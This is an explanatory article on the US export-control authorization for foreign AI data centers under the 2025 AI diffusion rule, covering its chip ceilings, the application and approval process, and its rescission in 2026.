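# National Verified End User authorizations and the security conditions for foreign data centers

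## What the authorization was, where it came from and how it ended

A National Validated End User authorization (NVEU) was a standing approval, under US export law, for a company to receive advanced AI chips at its data centers in one named country. The holder could buy chips without a new license for each order, up to a ceiling that rose every quarter until 2027. In return, it had to meet conditions on its owners, staff, suppliers, cybersecurity and customers, and open its records to US officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, introduced the authorization in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI diffusion rule. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

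The V in NVEU stands for "Validated" in the regulation and "Verified" in the White House fact sheet on the rule. People use both words for the same thing.

### Why the United States licenses AI chips

An export license is the government's permission for a particular sale. Most goods leave the United States without one, but BIS keeps a list of goods that may need one. Its authority over those goods also applies abroad. A foreign firm that resells controlled chips to another country can need a license, and so can a foreign factory that makes chips with American technology. This is why Washington could set terms for, for example, a data center in Kenya that bought chips made in Taiwan.

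In October 2022 BIS began to require licenses for advanced AI chips going to China. Its stated concern was military and intelligence use, including weapons modeling, electronic warfare and mass surveillance. By January 2025 BIS was also concerned about AI models themselves, citing assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that they could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. Regulators cannot inspect every model, but they can control shipments of advanced chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of them over several months.

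BIS counts chips by their Total Processing Performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,824. The diffusion rule covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per unit of chip area was high enough. TPP measures only peak arithmetic, and how fast a real model runs also depends on memory and networking. But TPP can be added up across chips, so a regulator can describe a whole building with one number. The law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP is roughly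 1,700 advanced chips.

BIS was also trying to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how much each of an AI model's mathematical operations counts. A model produces meaningless output without them. A thief who obtains the weights has the model and can more easily remove its developer's safeguards, such as those against helping to build a weapon. The diffusion rule put the weights of the most advanced unpublished models under export control for the first time. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, and models no more capable than the best published one were exempt. BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability and conceded that better measures might come along.

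### Theft, diversion and rented computing power

BIS cited two risks to justify a worldwide rule. The first was diversion, in which chips reach unauthorized users after a legal sale. BIS pointed to public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls, but it did not estimate the size of that trade. The second was that model weights could leak. A single leak would be enough to lose control of them, because anyone with a copy can immediately send more copies anywhere. BIS thought some risk remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country, so it extended the license requirement to every country.

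The same document argues against simply refusing to sell. Foreign companies with large numbers of chips might find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and American developers might need big data centers abroad, and to store their models there, to stay ahead. BIS therefore chose to allow sales with conditions. That choice rested on its judgment that conditions on a known site with a known owner could reduce the danger enough to justify a large shipment. No data center ever operated under the authorization, so that judgment was never tested in practice.

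The wrong customer can also use a chip remotely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a remote customer rents the computing power of chips in somebody else's data center, usually through a cloud service, and never receives the hardware or software. For years BIS had advised that the export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity in this way, since the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s might therefore rent them in a third country, though WilmerHale calls the legal position on such rentals "less settled" than the position on direct sales. Under the NVEU conditions, the data center's owner accepted limits on what customers could do with rented chips. BIS did not write a general control on remote access until November 2026.

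### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups, commonly called tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and eighteen allies and partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS picked them because their governments had measures against diversion and because it expected firms there to use AI in ways that served common security interests. Companies based in these countries could generally get chips there without a license once they had certified a few things about the chips' use. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes (Country Group D:5), including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS continued to presume that it would refuse licenses for them. The remaining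 countries, well over a hundred, were in Tier 2.

A buyer in a Tier 2 country could take up to the roughly 1,700 chips a year mentioned above with only a notification to BIS. Beyond that the seller needed a license, which BIS would presumptively approve until the country reached its cap of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for 2025 through 2027. After that, BIS's policy was to deny licenses. The host government could raise the cap, at most doubling it, by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. A company that wanted to go beyond the cap had to become a validated end user. A company with an NVEU had its own allocation, rising to about 320,000 H100 equivalents in 2027, and its chips did not count against the country's total.

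Any company from outside Macau and the D:5 countries could apply for an NVEU, including companies from Tier 1, although summaries of the rule often describe it as the authorization for Tier 2 companies. The universal authorization (UVEU), a single approval covering data centers in many countries, was reserved for companies with headquarters in Tier 1. A Norwegian firm whose one big data center would be in Brazil would have had good reason to apply for an NVEU instead, because a UVEU holder could place only a small share of its total computing power in any one country outside Tier 1, whereas the NVEU had a fixed ceiling whatever the firm owned elsewhere.

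Paragraph 12 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, the list of conditions in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations, made companies from Tier 1 countries eligible if they met the standards. An NVEU applicant in a Tier 2 country also needed an arrangement between that country's government and the United States. BIS could revoke the authorization if either government withdrew from the arrangement.

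### From factories in China to data centers

The Validated End User program, which dates from June 2007, already let the government approve a buyer once instead of approving each sale. In a 2025 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the program's members as designated entities, in eligible places, that could receive listed goods under a general authorization instead of a license. It covered China and, later, India, and the goods were mostly for factories and laboratories. The first Chinese entries, in October 2007, included Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, and a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin, whose machine tools could be no more accurate than 13 microns. An Indian arm of General Electric followed in 2009. Each entry named the company, the exact items and the street addresses where the items could go.

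BIS extended the program to data centers on 2 October 2024 with a rule in the Federal Register (2024). By then, exporting chips to many countries besides China, including the Gulf states, required a license, and BIS had come to think that the benefits of sending them to "highly trusted environments" could be significant. It renamed the existing authorization "General" and created a "Data Center" version, open to any country where the chips needed a license except those in the D:5 group. Applicants had to submit their security plans and, with rare exceptions, a list of current and potential customers. Their governments also had to give assurances to the Commerce and State Departments. BIS expected about ten applications.

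BIS split that version in two after barely three months. The October rule had no numerical ceiling, and BIS meant to tailor the conditions to each applicant in an approval letter. In January 2025 it added ceilings and wrote one set of conditions for every applicant into Supplement No. 10, although it kept the right to require more of a national applicant in a riskier location. Because the January rule required a license almost everywhere, a program for perhaps ten companies became the main route to a large data center in most of the world.

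### Suspended, then repealed

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to comply with the three most demanding paragraphs of Supplement No. 10, which cover baseline security (paragraph 14), cybersecurity specific to AI (15) and vetting staff (18).

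Neither date mattered in the end, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told his staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

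Commerce's stated reasons for rescinding the rule were that it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* describes opposition from chipmakers, Microsoft and the European Commission. Nvidia and AMD argued that limits could push countries toward Chinese suppliers. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI. The European Commission objected to "second-tier status" for EU members. Only ten of the 27 members were in Tier 1; Poland and Portugal were among the seventeen that were not. These objections were to sorting countries and capping sales, and there was much less discussion of whether the security conditions were sensible.

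Commerce announced the rescission in a press release, but removing a regulation requires another published rule, so Supplement No. 10 was still part of the regulations on 26 August 2026, more than fifteen months later. Meanwhile, BIS tried to write a replacement. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that went to other agencies in February 2026 and disappeared from the official tracker in March. It, too, would have scaled the requirements to the size of the installation, with on-site inspections for medium-sized ones and intergovernmental security assurances for the largest, but it would also have required the largest buyers to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

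BIS had to publish the name of every validated end user in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748. The copy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, current to 17 May 2026, lists four in China and one in India, all labeled "General", and no data centers, either universal or national. The amendment notes under the list record only one change after January 2025, on 31 December 2025, so a data center is unlikely to have been added and later removed. The list does not show how many companies applied or began to prepare, but with no data center listed, there is no worked example of the conditions in Supplement No. 10.

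The authorization formally ended with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force from 19 November 2026, which states that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the country tiers and the data-center version of the Validated End User program among the parts removed, and BIS also removed the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the diffusion rule's license exception for companies that manufacture or store the chips, and its claim of jurisdiction over foreign-made chips bound for any country.

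The current rules are closer to the system before 2025, with additions. Exporting chips again requires a license for the countries where it did before the diffusion rule, and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the seller files reports. A Malaysian company that wants H100s in Malaysia therefore depends on licenses again and has no validated status to apply for. A Polish company in Poland ordinarily needs no license, unless its data center will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

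## How much computing power a company could install

The Bureau of Industry and Security's diffusion rule listed the NVEU limit for each quarter in total processing performance (TPP), so an applicant in January 2025 could look up how much computing power it might be allowed to run in late 2026.

| Quarter | Ceiling in TPP | H100s that fit (ceiling ÷ 15,824) | Rise since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
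| 2025 Q1 | 633,000,000 | 40,002 | – |
| 2025 Q2 | 949,500,000 | 60,003 | about 20,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,005 | about 20,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,006 | about 20,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,007 | about 20,000 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,010 | about 50,000 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,013 | about 50,000 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,017 | about 50,000 |
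| 2027 Q1–Q4 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,020 | about 50,000 |

The third column divides each ceiling by the TPP of one H100 and drops the fraction. For the first row, 633,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 40,002.5, so the ceiling allows 40,002 chips. Because the results are so close to round thousands, BIS probably started from a round number of chips and calculated each ceiling from it. With a TPP of 15,825 per H100, every row comes out exactly, from 40,000 to 320,000. The White House fact sheet also gives the final figure as 320,000 advanced chips.

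BIS published no ceilings beyond 2027. It planned to review them every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

### What counted toward the ceiling

Each row is the total a company could have in place during that quarter. An operator that installed 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 could add 20,000 in the second. Adding up the rows as if they were quarterly purchase allowances would give about 1.38 million H100s, more than four times the real limit. A company that bought no chips until 2027 could still install all 320,000 at once.

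Only chips above the control threshold counted toward the allowance. Chips stopped counting if they failed or if the company lost, relocated or resold them. BIS started counting exports on 13 January 2025. It stated that chips shipped before 2025 did not count toward the country cap, but it was less explicit about chips an NVEU holder already owned.

The ceiling applied separately to each company in each country. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical company in Mumbai that wants data centers in Kenya and Israel. The company would have needed a separate NVEU authorization for each country and would have had a separate ceiling in each, allowing it up to 640,000 H100 equivalents across the two by 2027.

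Several NVEU holders could operate in the same country, and their chips did not count toward the national cap, so BIS set no numerical limit on what a country could host through validated companies. Three NVEU holders in Kenya could together have held 960,000 H100 equivalents in 2027, while all other buyers there shared about 50,000. BIS could still limit the total by approving fewer companies.

The NVEU paragraph that sets the ceiling has no rule for counting related companies' chips together. By contrast, for small orders BIS added up everything under a single ultimate parent, and for universal end users it counted the chips of all parents and subsidiaries. Read literally, the NVEU paragraph might have given two sister companies a ceiling each, though BIS could have refused the second application.

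### Four routes to 60,000 chips

Suppose the Mumbai company wants 60,000 H100s at one site in Kenya. That is 60,000 × 15,824 = 949,440,000 TPP. Kenya was in Tier 2, where a buyer had four ways to get computing power.

| Route | Limit | In H100s | Room for 60,000 at one Kenyan site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per calendar year | 1,699 a year | Never in practice (36 calendar years) |
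| License within the country cap | 790,000,000 TPP for all buyers in Kenya, 2025–2027 | 49,924 | Never, unless Washington raised Kenya's cap |
| NVEU | The quarterly ceiling | 40,002 rising to 320,020 | From the second quarter of 2025 |
| Renting from a universal end user | 7% of the provider's total computing power in any one Tier 2 country | Depends on the provider | Once the provider owned about 857,000 H100 equivalents |

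For a short time, the company also needed none of these, because a sale to Kenya required no license until the compliance date of 15 May 2025. Chips already on a ship or plane that day had until 16 June to arrive. Sales to the Gulf were already subject to the older license requirement.

The annual limit on small orders was 26,900,000 TPP, which allowed 1,699 H100s (1,700 would have exceeded it by 800 TPP). The limit covered shipments from all sellers, and BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so splitting an order among subsidiaries would not have raised it. Sellers had to ship directly, not through distributors. The White House had universities, hospitals and research organizations in mind as buyers. From 2025 through 2027, the Mumbai company could have bought 5,097 H100s this way.

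**An ordinary license** could not have covered the order, which is about 10,000 chips larger than Kenya's entire cap. A smaller order could have qualified, but it might have left little for other buyers. The cap was not divided into quarterly amounts, so a license for 45,000 H100s in 2025 would have used 90% of it through the end of 2027. A company also could not reserve a share for later, because BIS wanted a purchase order for the actual quantity and the license would normally last one year. If Kenya had given Washington the assurances needed to double its cap, all 60,000 chips would have fit, provided that licenses to other buyers totaled no more than about 39,800 chips.

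**The NVEU.** The first-quarter ceiling of 40,000 H100s was lower than the country cap, but by the time sellers had to comply, the second-quarter ceiling of 949,500,000 TPP applied. That was enough for the whole order, with 60,000 TPP left over, less than the TPP of four H100s. From July the company could have begun adding another 20,000 H100s. Getting approved was harder, because BIS had to accept the company and its home country, India, needed an arrangement with the United States. If approval had taken a year from May 2025, the ceiling would have been 170,000 H100s by the time the first chips arrived.

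A company could rent computing power from a universal end user, which could place at most 7% of its total computing power in any one country outside Tier 1 and at most 25% in all such countries together. To put 60,000 H100s in Kenya, the provider needed 60,000 ÷ 0.07, or about 857,000, worldwide, and the 7% limit covered all its Kenyan customers combined. The limit grew as the provider bought more chips and had no quarterly schedule. However, the provider had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data center, so notice on 15 May 2025 would have meant first deliveries on 11 November, in the fourth quarter. A data center that BIS already knew about could have received chips sooner.

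The Mumbai company would not have needed its own authorization to rent chips from a provider that both owned and operated them. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed validated status. Neither renting nor holding an NVEU would have allowed the Mumbai company to use data centers in Kenya to train the largest models.

Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned companies in Tier 2 that falling behind local rivals, or behind universal end users operating in their country, "could be existential". The firm was offering to help with applications, and the numbers only partly support its warning. A universal end user's 7% country limit exceeds the 2027 NVEU ceiling of 320,000 H100 equivalents only once it owns about 4.6 million in total (320,000 ÷ 0.07). If it owned fewer, a validated national company could have been the larger operator in its own market.

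The small-order exception ended along with the NVEU: Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists both among the provisions that BIS removed.

### The same ceiling with newer chips

BIS set the ceiling in TPP, so the number of chips it allowed depended on the chip model. NVIDIA reports that a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, its current generation, performs 700 exaflops (700 million trillion operations per second) on 8-bit numbers. That is 17,500 trillion operations per second per GPU, which gives a TPP of 140,000 (17,500 × 8). NVIDIA's 4-bit figure for training gives the same TPP (35,000 × 4).

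The 2027 ceiling then comes to 5,064,000,000 ÷ 140,000, or 36,171 Rubin GPUs, about one for every nine H100s it would allow. They would fill roughly 500 of the 72-GPU racks in which Nvidia sells them. The 40,000-GPU site, designed for 100 megawatts, would have exceeded the 2027 ceiling by about a tenth. If BIS had counted the higher 4-bit figure, which is for running models instead of training them, a Rubin GPU would have a TPP of 200,000 and the ceiling would have allowed only 25,320.

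The Mumbai company's plan fails on every route that involves buying these chips. Sixty thousand Rubin GPUs have a TPP of 8.4 billion, two-thirds more than the highest ceiling BIS ever published. Kenya's entire cap would have been 5,642 GPUs. The small-order exception would have covered 192 GPUs a year, less than three racks.

A company at its ceiling would have had to remove older chips to install newer ones. An operator with 320,000 H100s, for example, would have had to sell or scrap about 8,850 of them before installing 1,000 Rubin GPUs. The rules allowed this because resold chips no longer counted toward the ceiling, but any resale was itself subject to export controls.

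The newest chips have improved even faster in ways that TPP doesn't measure. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. Each request in its test case has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) of stored context and about 1,000 new ones, so memory and the links between chips matter as much as arithmetic. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, the generation before Rubin, can serve eight times as many requests as the H200, an older chip with the same TPP as the H100. It expects Rubin to serve about 2.2 times as many as the GB300.

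Multiplying those estimates makes one Rubin GPU equivalent to about 17.6 H200s for this kind of work, although its TPP is only 8.8 times as high. A company that filled its 2027 ceiling with Rubin GPUs could therefore have served about twice as many agents as one that filled it with H200s. However, Epoch AI calculated its index from hardware specifications. When Epoch AI tested the index by running a model called Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. If the older chips come closer to their predictions, much of Rubin's advantage disappears.

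The issue has continued since the NVEU ended, because BIS still sets thresholds in TPP. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP needs a license for its chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that threshold to about 750 H100s or H200s. The same threshold equals only 85 Rubin GPUs, a little more than one rack.

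### Was the ceiling a year behind?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that its ceilings were "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the clusters it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. It based this on an "extensive analysis" of cluster sizes and their growth, which the rule does not reproduce. If each ceiling in the table was a year behind, moving the ceilings back a year shows that BIS expected the leading developers to need clusters of about 120,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025, 270,000 at the end of that year, and 320,000 throughout 2026.

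Epoch AI estimated that the largest site, Colossus 2, would have 1.11 million H100 equivalents in early November 2026, according to iXBT's *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). Colossus 2 is a Memphis data center belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The estimate is 3.5 times the implied forecast and 4.1 times the NVEU ceiling for the same quarter. An undated Epoch AI ranking in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* lists four more sites with between 584,000 and 818,000 H100 equivalents.

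How many months that gap represents depends on how fast the largest sites have grown. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, which found that the leading AI supercomputers had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that pace, the largest site would have reached the late-2026 ceiling of 270,000 H100 equivalents about 18 months earlier. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If the largest sites had grown that fast, the lag would be about 14 months.

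For 2025 the same method gives only rough estimates, since it projects backward from a single measured site. Growth of 2.5 times a year implies that the largest site had about 220,000 H100 equivalents in February 2025, when the ceiling was 40,000, and about 440,000 in November 2025, when it was 100,000. The ceiling therefore lagged the largest site by roughly 22 months in February and 20 months in November. By these estimates, BIS was stricter than it had announced, especially at the beginning.

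However, BIS was describing the cluster that a developer would need to train a leading model, not a whole data center. Companies also use their biggest sites to run models for customers and for smaller experiments. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the claimed 12-month lag would be right for late 2026 if the most demanding training runs needed about 675,000 H100 equivalents, or 60% of Colossus 2, which is plausible. A developer might also link several sites for one run, which would make the true lag longer. Nobody can settle this to within a few months without knowing how many chips the leading training runs used. The claim fairly describes BIS's intention but probably somewhat overstates how close the ceiling came.

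It would have become less accurate in 2027, when the ceiling stayed at 320,000 for four quarters. If the largest sites keep growing 2.5 times a year, the lag will exceed two years before the end of 2027. Epoch AI's page on *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100 equivalents there in the last quarter of 2028, sixteen times the last ceiling BIS published.

For most operators, though, the ceiling was high. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported Epoch AI's July 2026 count of more than 60 very large sites, some of them still under construction, with a total of about 12 million H100 equivalents. That averages just under 200,000 per site, and the NVEU ceiling for that quarter was 220,000, so a validated company could have run a site as large as the average one in that group.

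One of the five largest sites in Kiplinger's ranking, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, is in a former Tier 2 country. It has 584,000 H100 equivalents, more than eleven times the country cap. No single NVEU holder could have installed that much there, even in 2027. But the ceiling applied to each chip owner rather than to the building, so three NVEU holders sharing the site could have reached that total by the end of 2026.

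## Applying: who filed, what they submitted and who decided

A company applied for an NVEU by sending a package to Room 2099B of the Commerce Department in Washington, marked as a request for a national data-center authorization. The applicant wrote a long description of itself, whereas a seller seeking an ordinary license fills in numbered blocks on an online form. Applications followed the BIS procedure for advisory opinions, which are the agency's written answers to companies' questions about the export rules.

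### The owner filed, and the operator needed its own approval

Several companies often share one data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed five roles that different firms may fill: owning the building, guarding it, owning the chips, securing the computer systems and using the computing power. The bureau made the owner of the chips the applicant.

Suppose the Mumbai company that wants 60,000 H100s in Kenya owns the chips but rents a hall from a Nairobi landlord, and pays one firm to run the machines and another to provide security. The Mumbai company files the application. The firm that runs the machines is the operator and needs its own NVEU for Kenya. The landlord and the security firm need no authorization. But if the Mumbai company cannot itself vouch for their part of the conditions, it has to name them to BIS and submit their written assurances that they will follow Supplement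 No. 10.

BIS's explanations did not always match the regulation. BIS wrote in the rule's preamble and in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it "may" require such assurances, but the regulation made them compulsory. The preamble also let the operator hold either kind of data-center authorization, while the regulation required an NVEU. A regulation's text normally prevails over its preamble, so if the Mumbai company had hired an American cloud provider with a universal authorization, the provider would have needed an NVEU as well, even though it could already do the same work in Kenya with its own chips.

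BIS also left "operator" undefined. A contractor that replaces failed servers and a company that runs the whole cloud platform could both be said to operate the chips, but only the second is an obvious candidate for its own NVEU. Companies that would own and operate a site together had to file a joint application. BIS did not explain whether a joint application led to one authorization or two, or whether the same chips would count against both companies' ceilings.

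BIS allowed transfers between one holder's authorized sites, so the Mumbai company could have moved chips from Kenya to Israel once it had the separate authorization required there. It would have needed separate permission to sell the same chips to a neighbor in Nairobi. It is less clear how the company could have added a second building in Kenya. Universal holders could add a site by notifying BIS 180 days ahead, but BIS wrote no such procedure for national holders, whose applications had to list every address in the country. The company would presumably have had to go back to BIS with the new address.

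### What went into the file

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what every applicant had to submit. BIS wrote the data-center part in October 2024, then revised four items and added one in January 2025. After those changes, a national applicant's file contained the following:

| Subject | What the applicant submitted |
|---|---|
| The company | All names it used, its addresses in the country, owners, subsidiaries, joint ventures, and any dealings with governments or armed forces |
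| The chips | Each item's classification number, performance and intended use, and why the data center needed it |
| Restricted parties | Dealings with governments or armed forces in Macau and D:5 countries, and with organizations on two US lists of restricted companies and military end users |
| Customers | A list of current and potential customers |
| Sites and staff | Physical and computer security at each site, and the rules on which employees could get in |
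| Information security | Plans for cybersecurity, activity logs, personnel and incidents, the computing power each use required, and, for a cloud provider, how it controlled customers' access |
| Network | The network's design and the firms that provided its services |
| Suppliers | A plan to limit certain Chinese equipment |
| Compliance | Staff training on export controls, compliance procedures and record-keeping |
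| Location | How the company would verify that the chips had not left the country |
| Signed statement | A promise to follow the rules and to let US officials inspect the site |

Only national applicants had to submit a list of current and potential customers. BIS had asked for it from every data center in October 2024 but dropped it for universal applicants in January 2025. Applicants could omit the list if the law prevented disclosure or in similarly exceptional circumstances. BIS did not define "potential" customers, which is a problem for a data center that has not been built yet. A cloud provider would also have been disclosing its sales prospects to a foreign government, and BIS would have continued to ask for current customers in later reports.

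BIS made the supplier requirement much looser between the October 2024 and January 2025 versions. The October version required a plan that kept all Chinese equipment out of the data center and all Chinese vendors out of the supply chain, which, taken literally, excluded Chinese power supplies and cooling fans. The January version covered only the equipment named in paragraph 3 of Supplement No. 10, chiefly advanced chips, networking gear and products that US telecommunications regulators had listed as security risks.

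In January, BIS also narrowed a question in the October data-center part about dealings with any government or armed forces, limiting it to Macau and the D:5 countries. This change had less effect because BIS left a broader version in the part that all applicants completed, so a company still had to describe its contracts with its own government.

The proof-of-location requirement was new in January and applied only to national applicants. BIS gave the example of measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the data center and a secure server nearby, since a reply from a chip that had been moved abroad would take too long.

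The applicant also had to show that it could meet the conditions in Supplement No. 10, though it did not have to meet all of them yet. Under paragraph 1, it could show either a record of running large data centers securely or a "credible plan" to do so, which meant newcomers could qualify. An applicant in 2025 only had to promise to meet the three most demanding paragraphs by their later deadline, so BIS could have approved a company before it had built the most expensive protections.

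### Four departments and a unanimous vote

Under *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an End-User Review Committee decided on applications. Commerce chaired the committee, which also included the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, other agencies. BIS wrote these procedures in June 2007, when it created the original program with the Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), and later used them unchanged for data centers.

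All four members of the committee had to agree to approve a company or to add items to an existing approval. A majority of three was enough to remove a company or an item.

A department that disagreed with the result could take the case to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a higher interagency body that also hears disputes over ordinary licenses. Supplement No. 9 gave applicants no such right. However, BIS stated that refusing an NVEU would not create a new license requirement or make the company ineligible for licenses.

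The committee could also consider companies that the US government itself put forward, and those companies were free to decline.

BIS had described the test in its October 2024 Federal Register rule. The agencies would look at the company's record on US export controls, its ability to meet the conditions, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its plans for acquiring technology and its willingness to accept inspections. They would also consider the host country's export controls and whether it followed international agreements on them. BIS gave these factors no weights or minimum scores.

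BIS promised not to add to the requirements in Supplement No. 10 as a condition of approving universal applicants, but it could do so for a national applicant in a riskier location. A department with doubts about Kenya could therefore have withheld its vote until the Mumbai company accepted an extra condition.

### How long it would take

BIS set itself a target of 30 days from receipt for complete universal applications, qualified by "as appropriate". The paragraph on national applications has no target, but Supplement No. 9 gave the committee 30 calendar days to decide on any validated end user, so in effect the committee had a deadline for national applications too.

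The 30-day count began only when all the agencies had the complete application, and BIS set no limit on how long circulating it could take. The count also stopped while the committee waited for more information from the applicant. The committee would probably have had questions, because the file was long and there was no earlier data-center approval to follow.

### The arrangement between governments

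Two passages in the rule conflict on whether an applicant needed a government's help. In section 748.15, the main section on validated end users, BIS wrote that assurances between the United States and the country where the data center would operate "may be sought before a NVEU is granted". But paragraph 12 of Supplement No. 10 made companies from outside Tier 1 eligible only if there was a "government-to-government arrangement between their government and the United States".

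The passages also seem to refer to different governments. For the Mumbai company's site in Kenya, section 748.15 refers to the Kenyan government. Paragraph 12 most naturally refers to the Indian government, although it later mentions a universal holder's ability to operate "in that country", which fits Kenya better. A Kenyan company building in Kenya would not have had this problem. A cautious adviser would have told the Mumbai company to approach both governments.

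If the arrangement was compulsory, an applicant whose government had not made one could not succeed, however good its security was. The company could not negotiate or sign the arrangement itself, so it could only lobby its government and in the meantime buy chips under the country cap or the small-order exception, or rent them from a universal holder. If the arrangement was optional, BIS could have approved a strong company in a country with no agreement, or asked for assurances while it reviewed the application.

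The first reading is more convincing. Paragraph 12 concerns eligibility, and section 748.15 itself required national applicants to follow Supplement No. 10. "May be sought" also makes sense on this reading, because some national applicants came from Tier 1. Paragraph 12 did not require an arrangement for a Norwegian company building in Brazil, but BIS could still have asked Brazil for assurances. The October 2024 rule also supports this reading, because BIS wrote that an applicant's national government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments. Hughes Hubbard & Reed treated the arrangement as mandatory too in its January 2025 client alert, though it applied the condition to universal holders as well, while paragraph 12 applies it only to national ones. Universal holders risked losing access to a country if an existing arrangement ended, but BIS did not make them wait for one.

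The two readings might have differed little in practice. The committee had to be unanimous, so the State Department could have insisted on an arrangement even if the regulation did not require one. The optional reading mattered mainly because it would have let all four departments agree to an exception.

The bigger problem was probably that the arrangement was, in Hughes Hubbard & Reed's words, "as-yet-undefined". BIS published no model text and did not explain what a government had to promise, or whether a treaty, a memorandum or an exchange of letters would be enough. It was a little more specific about the separate assurances that could double a country's cap. A license applicant could name the foreign officials the US government should contact, and BIS would publish a list of countries that had given the assurances. It did not explain whether a country on that list would also count as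 having an arrangement for NVEU purposes.

Commerce announced the rescission before the public comment period had ended, and BIS never resolved the conflict.

The draft replacement for the rule, which Commerce withdrew in 2026, also called for assurances between governments, but according to Tom's Hardware only when one organization installed 200,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips in a country. The NVEU version had no minimum size, so the Mumbai company would have needed an arrangement whether for 5,000 chips or 60,000.

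### Approval, the public list and code C77

A successful applicant received a letter from BIS. Most of the conditions were in Supplement No. 10, so the letter mainly served as proof to sellers that the company could receive chips at the listed addresses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then added the company to the public list in Supplement No. 7. Entries can be narrow. In a 2024 copy of the list, for example, some of the chip technology that AMD's Chinese subsidiary could receive was limited to commercial products. A data-center company could have its head office listed instead of the site, which would have kept the site's address off the list. It could use the letter until BIS updated the list.

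Before the first shipment, the seller had to get the company to certify how it would use the chips and that it would follow the conditions. Because these sales had no license number, exporters needed another way to report them in the government's electronic export records. On 29 January 2025, *New BIS License Types C76* (2025) gave them two codes, C76 for universal holders and C77 for national ones. The system would reject a C77 filing for Macau or a D:5 country. The notice describes no automatic check that the buyer had an authorization for the destination country, so the seller had to look that up.

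### How durable was the status?

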